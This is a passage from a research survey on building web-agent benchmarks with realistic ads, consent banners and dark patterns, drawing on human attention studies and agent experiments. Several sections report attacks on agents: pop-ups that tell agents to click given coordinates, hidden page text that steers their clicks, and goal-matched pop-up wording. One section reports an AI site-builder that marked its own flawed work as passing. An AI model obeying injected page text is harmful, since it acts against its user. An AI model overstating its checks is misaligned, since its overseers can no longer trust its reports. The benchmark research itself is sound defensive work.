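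Distractors also tend to appear together, because a site that earns money from ads often has reason to ask for consent and to collect email addresses. Suppose 50% of sites show a consent banner and 20% show a newsletter dialog. If the two are independent, 10% of sites show both, but if every site with the dialog also has the banner, 20% do. An agent with a tight step limit may have enough steps to close one overlay but not two, so its success rate could differ between the two cases even though each distractor is equally common in both. A crawler should store everything that appeared during a visit, and when it appeared, as one record so that a benchmark can sample whole visits.

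### Ads that people meet in ordinary browsing

*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam et al., 2023) is the most useful field study of ads in everyday browsing. Its participants, American adults who used Chrome as their main browser on a laptop or desktop, installed an extension that recorded the ads on every page they loaded and whether each ad entered the visible part of the window. During the first week, the extension only recorded ads. During the second, it replaced each person's ads with those of a randomly chosen partner, because the study mainly tested how well ad targeting works.

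The 244 people who completed both weeks had 314,762 ads recorded, 88,604 of them in the unaltered first week. That first week averaged 363 ads per person, or about 52 a day. On average, only 27.2% of a person's first-week ads came into view, which suggests around 14 visible ads a day. People clicked on 0.057% of the ads they viewed.

When a researcher visited 150 of the participants' pages and counted the ads by hand, the extension's median coverage was 80%, so the true number of ads was probably higher than the study's count. But some of the 402 people who started could not continue because they had collected too few ads, which raises the average among those who remained. The extension also recorded nothing on phones.

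Zeng, McAmis and colleagues (2022) counted ads over a fixed number of page loads in *What Factors Affect Targeting and Bids in Online Advertising?*, so their data give a rate per page, which a daily count doesn't. In December 2021, 286 Americans each loaded ten assigned websites twice in their own browsers. An extension scrolled to every ad it found and recorded 41,032 ads, or 143.5 per person over 20 page loads. That is 7.2 ads per page, about seven times the rate in Moti and colleagues' crawl of children's sites.

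The ten sites were not typical, because Zeng and colleagues chose them from sites that run a particular kind of ad auction and reliably receive bids. They also excluded people who used ad blockers. Even on such sites, an agent that scrolled as little as the participants in the study by Lam and colleagues would see only about two of the 7.2 ads. An agent that reads the code of the whole page could also receive text from the others.

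In the ten-site study, ad content also depended on the site. Electronics made up 35.5% of the ads on PhoneArena, which reviews phones, and 1.0% of those on Business Insider. How often ads in some categories appeared also depended on the person. The 5% of participants who saw the most fitness ads received 26% of them, while the corresponding share for electronics was 11%. A benchmark that fills its ad spaces at random from one large collection would lose both patterns, and therefore many of the cases in which an ad resembles what the agent is looking for.

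Larger samples of volunteers exist, but none covers the whole web. For *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) installed a browser extension for 1,810 people, but studied ads only on Facebook.

### Data that could supply exposure

These studies measure what people meet, and they cover ads but not consent banners or dialogs. Sakib and colleagues' logs are closer to what an agent meets. Their browser-use agent visited 445 sites and clicked on something related to consent on 140 of them, or 31%. That is close to the share of sites with a banner in crawls from outside the EU, and most of the agents' browsing in this study was from the United States. The 31% is too low in that it leaves out banners the agent didn't click, but the researchers also chose the sites partly for having trackers, which probably makes banners more common. Counting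 one banner and one click per site is a simplification, because the agent made 273 consent clicks, almost two for each site where it made any, so a banner either took more than one click to clear or came back.

The available kinds of data complement each other:

| Data | What they supply | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Browser telemetry, as used by Ruth and colleagues | Page loads and time per site for a very large population | The content of the pages |
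| Browsing panels, as used by Shen and colleagues | Each person's visits in order | The content of the pages, which a separate scan has to supply |
| Ads from volunteers' browsers, as collected by Lam and colleagues | Real ads, the sites that showed them and whether they entered view | Banners, dialogs and agents |
| Recorded work sessions, as collected by Yang and colleagues | Screens from tasks that people do | Published frequencies, and first visits to unfamiliar sites |
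| Agents' own logs, as collected by Sakib and colleagues | Pages, clicks and waiting times of an agent | Tasks from real users |

The last gap is important because Sakib and colleagues told their agents to visit ten pages per site and gave them no other goal. An agent that has to book a room would choose different pages and stop once it had the booking.

Companies that run browser agents have the data to fill this gap, since their systems already process screenshots and actions from real tasks. They could publish how often each distractor appears in each type of task without releasing the screenshots, which may contain private information.

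### Whose web the benchmark should copy

Even perfect data on human browsing could misstate an agent's exposure, because sites may treat agents differently. Sakib and colleagues found that agents met hidden bot checks on 17–24% of the pages they visited that ordinary crawlers also visited. For people, the figure was 9–12%. Because the checks are hidden, and sites refused agents no more often than people on inner pages, this difference alone adds nothing to the agent's screen. But it suggests that sites examined the agents more closely, and a site that does so could also show a visible challenge.

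Sites may soon find agents easier to recognise. *FP-Agent* (2026) presents a framework for fingerprinting seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome. Companies disagree about whether agents should identify themselves. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself. A shop that recognises an agent might block it or ask it to prove that it is human, which would add obstacles that people never meet. It might also send the agent a plain page without promotions, which would remove distractors that people normally see.

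The ads may differ too. Barford and colleagues noted that a visitor who opens the same page too many times can look like a bot and receive only a limited selection of ads. An agent that reloads a page whenever a step fails could also be shown this limited selection.

The distractor distribution should therefore match what the agent would meet on the web in the kind of browser people will run it in. A single distribution can't represent both a cloud browser with a fresh profile and a person's own browser with its cookies, accounts and extensions, so developers who expect both uses need two sets of results.

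Developers can estimate such a distribution directly by running their agent on a sample of real tasks and recording everything that appears. With 400 independent task runs, the estimate for a distractor that occurs in 5% of tasks would have a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But a distractor as rare as the cookie walls found on 0.6% of crawled sites would appear only two or three times if each task used one site. Developers still need to estimate how common rare distractors are from a large crawl, weighted to match the sites their agent visits.

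## What draws the attention of people and of agents

Exposure data show how often an agent meets a distractor, but not whether the distractor changes what the agent does. A crawler could store hundreds of properties of an ad or dialog, including its colour, movement, wording and position, so benchmark developers have to choose which to reproduce. They can start with research on human attention, then use studies of agents published since 2025 to check whether the properties that matter to people also matter to agents.

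### How people respond to ads while searching

An agent always has a task, so the most relevant human studies are of people searching for something. Benway and Lane (1998) introduced the term "banner blindness" for the tendency to overlook conspicuous graphics during a search. In one of their experiments, 55 of 71 participants couldn't recognise banners afterwards, even though the banners could have helped their search.

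Drèze and Hussherr (2003), in *Internet Advertising*, recruited 60 people in the centre of Paris and obtained usable eye-movement recordings from 49. Each person carried out five searches on web portals and saw eight pages with one banner each. On average, people looked at 3.96 of the eight banners, or 49%. Larger areas of a page drew more looks, but after allowing for size, position and type of content, people looked at ads less than at other content. They must therefore have recognised many ads from the corner of the eye. Experienced internet users did not avoid ads significantly more than beginners. Afterwards, only 47% of participants remembered seeing any banner.

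Psychologists disagree about what pulls attention away from a search, as Burke, Hornof and colleagues explain in *High-Cost Banner Blindness* (2004). One theory is that certain events, such as the sudden appearance of a new object, draw attention automatically. Folk and colleagues (1992) proposed instead that a distractor draws attention only if it shares a property with what the person is looking for. Under this second theory, blue text in an ad would distract someone scanning the page for a blue link, but a flashing red logo would not.

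In Burke and colleagues' first experiment, 12 adults looked for a short word among 19 others while two banners appeared in the search area. The banners were animated ads, static ads, blank spaces, or bright bars that flashed words from the same display. Average search times did not differ significantly among the four types. But people rated searches with flashing words as the most demanding, and they took 75% longer to find a target that lay between two such banners. The flashing words both moved and resembled the target, so we can't tell from this result which theory is right.

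In the second experiment, 24 students searched a mock news page for a headline whose exact wording they knew. They took 2.04 seconds on average with grey rectangles in the banner positions, 2.17 with static ads and 2.19 with animated ones. Ads slowed the search by 6% to 8%, and animation made no significant difference. When the students had to match a headline by its meaning, they took about six seconds, and ads had no significant effect.

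The students looked directly at a banner in 11.7% of trials, compared with 49% in the Paris study. They lost part of a bonus with every second they spent searching, while the participants in Paris received a flat fee. In a later memory test, the students claimed to recognise 20.1% of the banners that had appeared and 20.2% of those that had not, so they remembered practically none of them.

Other studies suggest that position and movement have no fixed effect on people:

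- In *Banner blindness*, Benway found that people missed banners more often when the banners were higher on the page and farther from other links.
- *Text Advertising Blindness* reports that people missed text ads on the right of the page more often than those at the top.
- An eye-tracking study of a hotel booking site, *The influence of banner position and user experience on recall* (2021), found better recall for banners in some positions.
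- In *Attention to Banner Ads and Their Effectiveness*, animated ads attracted less attention than static ones, but still influenced attitudes to the brand among people who didn't consciously notice them.

A distractor's form can affect how much attention it draws. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (2007) reported that ads that looked like system dialogs got many more clicks than regular banners. Clicking the X that appeared to close such an ad opened the advertiser's site.

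### What human data can contribute to a benchmark

Developers could use such data to estimate what people notice, to set a human baseline, or to rank distractors by severity.

Estimates of what people notice shouldn't change how often an item appears in a distractor distribution. An ad that half of all visitors never look at is still in every screenshot an agent takes of that part of the page. If developers left out ads that people tend to ignore, they would test agents on pages with fewer ads than real pages have.

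A human baseline is more useful, because it shows whether a task is still feasible with distractors and how much they hinder a competent user. In Burke and colleagues' headline search, ads slowed people by about 0.15 seconds at most, and error rates stayed low. In StressWeb, people took extra steps because of pop-ups but failed no tasks. But for a baseline, people must do the same tasks as the agents under the same scoring rule, so figures from attention experiments can't replace one.

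Researchers and advertisers have already tested many ad formats on people, so using their results to rank distractors by severity would save the most work. However, the distractors that bother people most may not be the ones that cause agents to fail most often. An agent that works from occasional screenshots sees only still frames, not movement. An agent that reads page code can receive text that no person sees.

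### How agents respond to ads

Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, built a hotel booking site with a banner ad and a sponsored listing. They gave four agents ten requests, most for romantic holidays, and ran each request ten times. The agents were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all run through the browser-use framework, and OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots.

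GPT-4o and Claude each clicked the banner 59 times in 100 runs, Operator 47 times and Gemini 29 times. People clicked far less often, on 0.057% of the ads they viewed in the field study by Lam and colleagues. But the ads shown to the agents offered hotels that suited many of the requests, so an agent could complete its task by booking one. A click on a relevant ad shows that the agent noticed and used it, but the ad may not have distracted the agent.

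A follow-up, *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025), tested the same agents on a copy of an Austrian news site. The agents had to take out a subscription, and several links and banners led to the subscription page. The researchers then varied the code of the side banners. The table shows in how many of ten runs each model clicked a side banner.

| Side banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
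|---|---|---|---|
| Linked image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linked image with "Order Now" drawn into it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image with a real button on top | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Image with an accessibility label in the code | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Image with a text description placed off-screen | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The first and last banners look the same to a person, but the off-screen text changed the models' behaviour completely because browser-use passes elements and text from the page code to the model. Operator, which doesn't depend on the code, used the "Subscribe" link at the top of the page and didn't click a side banner even when the banner had a real button.

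Position also mattered, but differently than it does for people. When both side banners had a button, the models clicked only the left one, which suggests that they took the first suitable element they came to. When a coupon was ten screens down an endless feed, the models scrolled only 0.7 to 2.5 times per run on average, and none reached it.

Movement affected the agents mainly through timing. A rotating panel showed a coupon code on its third slide. Claude found the code in every run because it was slow enough to still be on the page when the slide appeared, while faster models left too early. Operator used the panel's controls to reach the slide. A benchmark should therefore reproduce how long each frame stays on screen, but people's annoyance with animated ads is little reason to treat those ads as more severe distractors for agents.

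The models also responded differently to three cookie banners while summarising an article. Claude and Gemini accepted all cookies in every run with an ignorable footer and in every run with a dialog that blocked the page. GPT-4o ignored the footer in every run but accepted the cookies in eight of ten runs with the dialog. None of the models accepted the cookies when a third banner used aggressive wording, with the claim that "97.3% of users choose full activation".

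### Whether human rankings carry over to agents

Dark patterns do not belong in a distribution of benign distractors, but studies of them offer the most detailed comparison of people and agents on the same pages. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted nine types of dark pattern into 55 live websites and tested 29 people and five agents. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%, with no detectable overall difference between people and agents. Of the 29 people, 25 thought the inserted patterns belonged to the websites.

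*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that agents followed dark patterns much more often than people did. Across 600 tasks on generated websites, six agents followed the dark pattern in 60% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. On 100 tasks from saved copies of real websites, the rates were 55% to 71% for the agents and 33% for people.

The two studies also disagree about how similarly people and agents rank the types. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two groups rank the types in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The correlation between people and the average agent is 0.92 for the nine types in Guo and colleagues' data but only 0.14 for the six types in Cuvin and colleagues' data. The table shows how often people and agents followed each type in the second study.

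| Dark pattern | People | Mean of six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking, such as an extra item in the basket | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| Obstruction, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel | 44.0% | 94.2% |
| Forced action, such as an unnecessary account | 33.8% | 62.4% |
| Misdirection, such as a question with a double negative | 23.3% | 55.1% |
| Urgency, such as a countdown | 22.7% | 69.4% |
| Social proof, such as a claim that many people are viewing the item | 17.7% | 85.6% |

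Social proof accounts for much of the mismatch. It was the least effective type on people but the second most effective on agents, and excluding it raises the correlation to 0.60. In Guo and colleagues' study, by contrast, people avoided 91% of fake social proof and agents avoided about 93%.

The tasks may explain this difference. Guo and colleagues wrote specific instructions, and their example of social proof urges the visitor to start a free trial that isn't part of the task. An agent can decline such an offer without losing anything. One of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks is to buy the "best" air fryer, so the agent has to look for evidence of quality, and a claim about popularity seems to help. Neither study varied this factor separately, so the explanation needs a direct test.

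How Cuvin and colleagues made their patterns could also have widened the gap. An agent attempted each generated task, and the researchers used the result to make the pattern harder. They did this only once, to avoid fitting the patterns to the agent, but it may still have favoured patterns that work on agents. This process can't explain why people also did much better on the saved copies of real sites.

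Individual agents can differ greatly even where average rankings agree. Guo and colleagues' data on pop-up ads and disguised ads (ads that look like normal controls) show this best.

| Who did the task | Input | Pop-up ads avoided | Disguised ads avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Screen | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| browser-use with GPT-5 | Screenshots and page code | 100% | 69.0% |
| browser-use with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screenshots and page code | 96.6% | 45.2% |
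| browser-use with Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshots and page code | 93.1% | 46.7% |
| Anthropic's agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshots | 65.5% | 83.9% |
| OpenAI's agent with GPT-4o | Screenshots | 65.5% | 83.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 avoided pop-ups better when it received page code as well as screenshots, but it avoided disguised ads better with screenshots alone. Guo and colleagues looked through the recordings to find out why. Many of the pop-ups that agents failed to avoid had a faint close button in the corner, which is easy to miss in a screenshot, but browser-use found the button in the code and drew a box around it. These boxes made disguised ads harder to recognize, because they sometimes enclosed an ad's button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it.

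Each percentage is based on only about 30 tasks, and none of the differences within a single type was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pattern is still plausible because the recordings show a mechanism for it. If it holds, there can't be one severity ranking even for agents, because the order of pop-up and disguised ads would reverse for the same model depending on its input.

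Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, also found that page code matters. They built TrickyArena, a set of four artificial websites with 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on and off. Six agents using GPT-4o fell for a single dark pattern in 41% of runs on average, with rates from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern.

The researchers then altered a pop-up for a premium subscription. In some versions they changed the code but kept the appearance almost the same, for instance by replacing the text on the buttons with images of words, and in others they changed the appearance but kept nearly the same code. The code changes cut the browser-use agent's task success by 83% in relative terms, and the visual changes cut it by 17%. Another agent, DoBrowser, failed every run with either kind of change. Each agent ran only three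 times on each version, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

An agent can have a low rate of falling for distractors simply because it is weak, as with SeeClick on Ma and colleagues' pop-ups. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed 50 runs in which weaker agents avoided the dark pattern but failed the task. In most, the agent got stuck or stopped before the pattern could take effect. This may also explain part of a trend that Cuvin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models. As model size grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rate of following dark patterns rose from 38.5% to 73.7%, while task success rose from 11.7% to 38.6%.

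None of these studies tested a model released after 2025, so their percentages probably don't describe current agents. The dependence on input is more likely to last, because a model can't use a label or button that its input leaves out.

### Content that matches the goal

Folk and colleagues' theory that distraction depends on what a person is looking for is the human theory that carries over best to agents. Stöckl and Nitu tested something similar with two requests for a Valentine's Day hotel. They added the Valentine's keyword to the image of a sponsored listing and compared the agents' choices before and after, in 20 runs per agent each time. Operator went from choosing the advertised hotel in no runs to choosing it in 12, and Claude went from none to eight. The effect was small for GPT-4o, which went from one to three, and for Gemini, which went from none to two.

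The sponsored listing was part of the hotel list, so an agent that noticed the keyword in the image could select the hotel in the normal way. That may be why this result differs from the finding that agents ignored "Order Now" when it was drawn into an image. Words in an image may influence which option an agent prefers, while the page code affects whether it recognises something to click.

Nitu and colleagues asked agents to enter a sweepstake on a site that offered entry only with a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude subscribed in all ten runs and Gemini in seven. When the agents had to report on sports articles, some of which were behind a paywall, no agent subscribed, even though a subscription would have made the task easier. The two offers were much the same, but only the first seemed to be a step towards the goal.

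In research on pop-up attacks, too, agents are most distracted by content that echoes the user's request, such as a pop-up button that Ma and colleagues reworded to fit the user's goal.

The parallel between people and agents is limited. Folk and colleagues' theory concerns visible properties, such as colour or shape, whereas agents respond to the meaning of words. People can also reject an ad by its appearance before they read it, which is probably why Benway and Lane's participants missed banners that would have helped them. An agent that reads the page code receives the words whether or not they look like an ad.

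Agents may also retain what people forget. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' air fryer tasks, a pop-up urged the visitor to buy a particular model before it was gone. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the pop-up with both a small and a large reasoning budget. With the small budget, it dismissed the message as marketing and chose another product, but with the large one, it later recalled the pop-up as a possible clue to quality and bought the advertised model. Stöckl and Nitu tracked ten terms from the banner in their study, such as the hotel's name and its discount, and found that Claude's final answers contained 36% of them on average. A distractor can therefore still affect an agent after being closed, and its wording matters even if the agent handles the dialog correctly.

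### What a crawl should record

Based on these results, a crawl should record each item's relevance to the task, its text in the page code, and the form of its close button, as well as its size, position and timing. Ratings of how annoying people find an item are less important.

**Relevance to the task.** An item's relevance depends on the agent's task, which a crawler doesn't know when it collects the page. The crawler should therefore store the type of page and the full text of each item, including words inside images, so that developers can later compare the text with each task in the benchmark. If the user asks for a double room from 12 to 14 May, an ad for "Double rooms from €89 in May" shares three of the request's five key terms (double, room, 12, 14 and May), while an ad for car insurance shares none. Counting shared words misses synonyms, so a language model could rate the match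 instead, with people checking a sample of its ratings.

Content that closely matches the task should appear in the benchmark as often as it does on the real sites. If developers write ads to fit each task, every run will contain the kind of content that distracts agents most.

**Text in the page code.** For each word and button, the crawler should record whether it appears in the DOM, in the accessibility tree, only as part of an image, or only as hidden text. A screenshot pasted into a test page would lose this information and turn an ad that browser-use models clicked in nine or ten out of ten runs into one that they never clicked. The crawler should record the same information for labels such as "Advertisement", because an agent may receive a button without the label beside it.

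**The form of the close button.** Chen and colleagues' results, described earlier, showed how much small models benefit from an easy way to dismiss an item. The crawler should store the button's size, contrast, position and wording, and whether it is labelled in the code. A cross that is clear on screen may have no label in the accessibility tree, and a labelled one may be hard to see. The crawler should also click the button to check that it closes the item, and count the clicks needed.

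Test designers should also note whether a dialog comes from the web page or from the browser itself. In Nitu and colleagues' tests, the agents at first couldn't complete tasks when the browser asked for permission to use their location, because they had no way to operate the browser's own dialogs. Browser-use avoided the problem by granting permission in advance, and Operator by refusing it automatically. A dialog that stops one agent may therefore never appear for another.

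## Putting sampled distractors into a test environment

A crawl gives benchmark developers records of real distractors. To test an agent with them, developers need pages the agent can act on, and they need to run each task with and without the distractors. They can send the agent to the live web, replay saved pages, insert distractors into a sandbox (a website that runs on their own machines), or draw pop-ups onto screenshots.

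| Method | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | Real distractors with their real timing | Low | Nothing to build, but slow runs and constant upkeep | A clean run of the same page |
| Replay of saved pages | Real layout and text | High on recorded paths | Recording, and matching rules for each site | Many ads, and anything that needs a live server |
| Insertion into a sandbox | As good as the records and the site | High | Building the site | The irregularity of real sites |
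| Drawing on screenshots | Appearance only | High | Lowest | Page code and working buttons |

### The live web, replay and sandboxes

Live sites provide real distractors but no reliable clean run, because an ad blocker removes only some distractors and two visits a minute apart may bring different ads. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that constant changes to sites also make it hard to check automatically whether an agent has succeeded. Tasks also expire, so the validation program of *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark of personalised web tasks, replays recorded action sequences before each evaluation round. If a sequence no longer works, a language model looks for another way to complete the task, and the program drops tasks that fail both checks.

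Replay keeps a site's content the same in every test run. A recorder saves every response the site sends, and a replay program returns the saved response when the browser repeats the request. *AgentHeal* (2026), which tests how agents recover from obstacles such as dead links and paywalls, replays 180 recorded cases because synthetic pages lack the untidy formatting of real ones.

Ads often fail to replay because of how pages load them. Reid, Poole and colleagues (2025) describe the loading process in *Archiving and Replaying Current Web Advertisements*. The site's code creates an ad space, an auction or sponsorship deal determines the ad, and a script fetches the ad and displays it, often inside a frame. Google's and Amazon's scripts put a random value in the frame's address. During replay, the script generates a different value, so the browser requests an address that isn't in the recording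 and the ad fails to load.

The same team's summary, *Problems With Archiving and Replaying Web Advertisements* (2025), reports results for 279 ads from 17 pages. The researchers captured all the files for 273 of them. Of these, 41% always replayed in their original page, 41% failed in some versions of the replay software, and 18% never replayed. Seventeen pages are a small sample, but capture almost always worked, so developers can take the saved image or video and insert it into the test environment themselves.

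In *From Blocking to Breaking*, Roongta, Zhou and colleagues (2024) checked Chrome's own replay tool by hand on 200 websites and found too many limitations to use it in their preliminary study of ad blockers. A benchmark that keeps only pages that replay without errors would probably show too little advertising, because pages with many ads have more parts that can fail.

Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) used a second kind of selection in *Weblica*, which builds training environments from recorded sites. Their program finds values that change between visits, such as timestamps and session tokens, and ignores them when it matches requests. They kept only the tasks that an agent completed on the replayed pages, 15,600 in all. That is sensible for training data, but a benchmark built this way would leave out pages whose distractors stopped the agent.

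Public archives don't solve these problems. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that an agent in the Wayback Machine gets an error when it reaches a page state that nobody archived, and that the archive limits request rates. Archived pages can also lack third-party content. *PixelConfig* (2026) found Meta's tracking script on 173 live sites, but 80 of the matching snapshots did not contain it.

A sandbox gives developers the most control, because they can reset the site before each run and add or remove one distractor at a time. Sandboxes have also become cheap to build. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rebuild 244 real websites as local copies. For the 84 sites with cost records, the model calls averaged $2.63 per site, excluding some calls and other computing costs.

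A copy that looks right may still not work. Xie and colleagues compared their automated copies of five sites with WebHarbor's, which people had built with AI coding tools. The automated copies looked more like the originals but passed 63.3% of the functional tests, compared with 76.7% for WebHarbor's. Speeding up a sandbox can also remove distractors. Kar and colleagues sped up their generated sites partly by skipping animations, which a test with animated ads would have to turn back on.

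Developers can also combine replay with insertion, as Wu and colleagues did with their saved web pages. For benign distractors, insertion into a sandbox or a saved page seems the best basis for a benchmark, because it allows paired runs and provides working buttons for the agent.

### Pop-ups that exist only in the picture

Drawing a pop-up onto a screenshot takes little code and works for any program, including desktop software that developers can't modify. Sun and colleagues used this method for AgentHijack. Their algorithm has six steps:

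1. Take a screenshot of the desktop.
2. Find the largest rectangle that contains no existing elements.
3. Set the pop-up to 960 by 540 pixels, a quarter of the 1,920-by-1,080 screen, and reduce its width or height if the rectangle is smaller.
4. Choose a random position inside the rectangle.
5. Draw the window, its text and an "OK" button.
6. Give the altered picture to the agent.

The pop-up leaves the target visible, so the method tests whether an agent ignores irrelevant content, but not whether it can clear an obstacle. In one of the published runs, UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked the pop-up even though nothing covered the button it needed. The method also makes pop-ups smaller on crowded screens, whereas a real dialog covers whatever is behind it.

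The paper is inconsistent about this placement. In the algorithm, the program looks for free space when the "overlap" setting is true. In the list of defaults, the setting is true, but according to the note beside it, the pop-up can then cover buttons. Checking the released code would help researchers interpret the scores.

The drawn button doesn't work, because the desktop contains no actual pop-up. A click on "OK" goes to whatever is at that point on the real screen, which is usually nothing if the pop-up was drawn in a free region. The agent loses a step and the drawn pop-up doesn't close.

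The scored pop-ups used text like the earlier example, with an instruction to click at given coordinates. Sun and colleagues took the drawing method from research on pop-up attacks.

### Pop-ups that exist only in the text

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite and adds pop-ups only to the accessibility tree. The benchmark tests whether agents act on things that their instructions, history or observations don't support. The researchers had seen that in OSWorld a pop-up's elements usually come at the end of the tree, while the page behind it stays listed. They reproduced this order on pages from WebArena, an older set of self-hosted websites. They gave a language model the structure of a real pop-up, and the model rewrote the text for the current task and gave every element an unused ID. A program then appended the result to the tree.

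Keeping the order of a real tree is a strength of this method, because position can affect which element an agent chooses. Eleven of the 13 models followed the pop-up in about 2% of cases or fewer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15%.

These low rates don't show that the agents could have continued the task. Each test is a frozen page where the model chooses one action, and a model that ignores the pop-up gets full marks. Zhang and colleagues point out that a click on the main page often closes a pop-up. But some dialogs block the page until the visitor answers, so an agent that ignored one would get stuck.

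The content is less realistic than the structure. In one published example, the template came from a mattress shop and the task was to buy a beauty product for under $20. The model replaced the products with items such as a $6.99 lip balm, but it kept a line inviting customers to text the word "MATTRESS" for offers and a condition limiting the discount to first orders of $699 or more. A real cosmetics shop would be unlikely to show this combination.

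The element IDs in the inserted lines also have a different format from those in the rest of the tree, so a model could learn to recognise the lines without understanding the pop-up. The researchers told the language model to make the first product match the user's task, so the shopping pop-ups fit the task far more often than real ads probably do.

### Drawing whole records

The mattress example mixes parts that never occur together, and a program that draws each property of a distractor separately will often do the same. Suppose half of the overlays in a crawl are consent banners at the bottom of the window with "Accept all" and "Reject all" buttons, and the other half are newsletter dialogs in the centre with an email field and a cross to close it. If the program draws the topic, position and controls independently, it produces eight equally likely combinations, only two of which exist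 in the crawl. The other six, such as a newsletter form at the bottom with a "Reject all" button, make up 75% of the generated overlays.

Each property still has the right frequency on its own, so comparing simple percentages wouldn't reveal the error. The error also gets worse as properties are added. With five properties linked this way, only 2 of 32 combinations, or 6%, are real.

The solution is to draw a whole record, meaning everything that appeared on one crawled page:

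1. From the task, determine the kind of site, and select records from such sites. The records should also match the agent's location, window size and browser profile.
2. Draw one record at random. Records without any distractors stay in the pool, because they determine how often nothing appears.
3. Copy the size, position, trigger and way of closing of every item in the record. Store positions relative to the edge or centre of the window, so that a banner at the bottom stays there if the window changes.
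4. Write new text with the same purpose, a similar length and the same degree of match with the task.
5. Insert each item as a working element of the page, so that the browser produces the picture, the DOM and the accessibility tree from the same source. If the original was in a frame or a shadow DOM, put the copy in one too.
6. Save the finished page and the random seed, then run the task with and without the distractors.

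If a task covers several pages of one site, the program should sample one recorded visit instead of a separate record for each page. Otherwise a consent banner could reappear after the agent has answered it.

Sampling whole records can't produce a combination that the crawl missed. A combination that occurs on 0.2% of hotel pages has a 37% chance of being absent from 500 randomly chosen pages (0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Developers who care about rare cases need a larger crawl or a separate stress test.

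### One record from crawl to test page

The task is again to book a double room for 12 to 14 May, this time on a fictional hotel's site in a sandbox. The agent uses a fresh browser profile in Frankfurt and a window of 1,280 by 720 pixels. The program selects records from hotel sites that a crawler visited under the same conditions and draws this invented one:

| Property | Consent banner | Newsletter dialog |
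|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,280 × 180 pixels, 25% of the window | 500 × 400 pixels, 22% of the window; its backdrop blocks the rest |
| Position | Bottom edge | Centre |
| Trigger | Page load | 15 seconds after the first page loads |
| Way of closing | "Accept all" or "Reject all", one click | Cross of 24 × 24 pixels, one click |
| Page code | In a frame from another domain | In the main DOM; the cross has no label |
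| Match with the task | None | Discount on hotel stays, no dates |

The program copies all of these properties except the wording. The new banner names the fictional hotel and its invented partners, and keeps the two button labels. The original dialog offered 10% off a first stay, so the new one could read "New here? Subscribers pay 10% less for their first booking." The new text should not mention May or double rooms, because the original didn't match the task that closely.

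The banner appears as soon as the test page loads. When the agent clicks either button, the banner disappears and the site stores a cookie that stops the banner from appearing on later pages. The dialog opens after 15 seconds, so an agent that leaves the first page after ten seconds never sees it, as on the crawled site.

The banner may have covered the booking button on the crawled page, but the sandbox hotel has a different layout. It is better to leave the banner at the bottom edge than to move it over the button, and to record whether it covers a control that the task needs. Developers can then compare how often banners cover needed controls across all test pages with how often they did in the crawl. If the two rates differ a lot, the layout of the sandbox sites needs to change.

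### Checking the altered pages

An inserted distractor can break a task by accident, and the resulting failures would look like distraction. A script can detect this by carrying out a known solution, including the clicks that close each distractor, and checking that the benchmark's scoring program marks the result as correct. Wu and colleagues checked by hand that each distractor looked as intended, appeared reliably and did not break the task.

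The builder of a page shouldn't be its only tester. In Xie and colleagues' project, the AI system that rebuilt the sites marked its own work as passing in 219 of 229 reports. A separate verifier, which could not edit the code, found well-supported faults in 39 of the 229, including at least 29 that had passed the builder's checks.

A script is given the location of every button, so its success doesn't show that the page is usable. Several people should therefore try each distracted task with the same window and time-outs as the agent. If they can't find how to close a dialog, developers should compare the page with its record. The insertion may have gone wrong, or the original site may have been just as hard to use. If the original site was just as hard to use, the page belongs in the benchmark, but its results need a separate label because people fail on it too. Developers should not drop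 pages just because agents fail on them, since that would repeat the selection in Kar and colleagues' recordings.

Each distractor's image in the screenshot also has to match its code. A program can check this by reading each item's bounding box from the browser and comparing it with the screenshot. It can then click the middle of the close button to confirm that the button receives the click, and click a covered control to confirm that the control doesn't. AgentHijack's pop-ups would fail this test because they have no code, and MIRAGE-Bench's would fail because they have no image.

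The screenshot and the tree agree when both match the original record. On real sites, a consent banner in a frame or shadow DOM may be visible in the screenshot but missing from the tree. If developers moved such a banner into the main DOM and labelled its buttons, agents that read page code could close it more easily than the original.

### Sharing the pages and keeping them out of training data

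Other researchers can reproduce a benchmark only if they can get its pages, but the most realistic material belongs to other people. Google did not release Huang and colleagues' test set, which consists of screenshots of other companies' pages. The team is preparing a public benchmark from a separate sample. Reid and colleagues put their archived ads on a public web page. Copyright rules differ between countries. Screenshots from users' browsers may also contain names, messages or account details.

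The sampling procedure avoids much of this problem. Developers can publish the measured properties of each record, the program that builds the pages, and the newly written text and images, while keeping the original screenshots private. Outsiders could then rebuild every test page, although they couldn't check the measurements against the originals.

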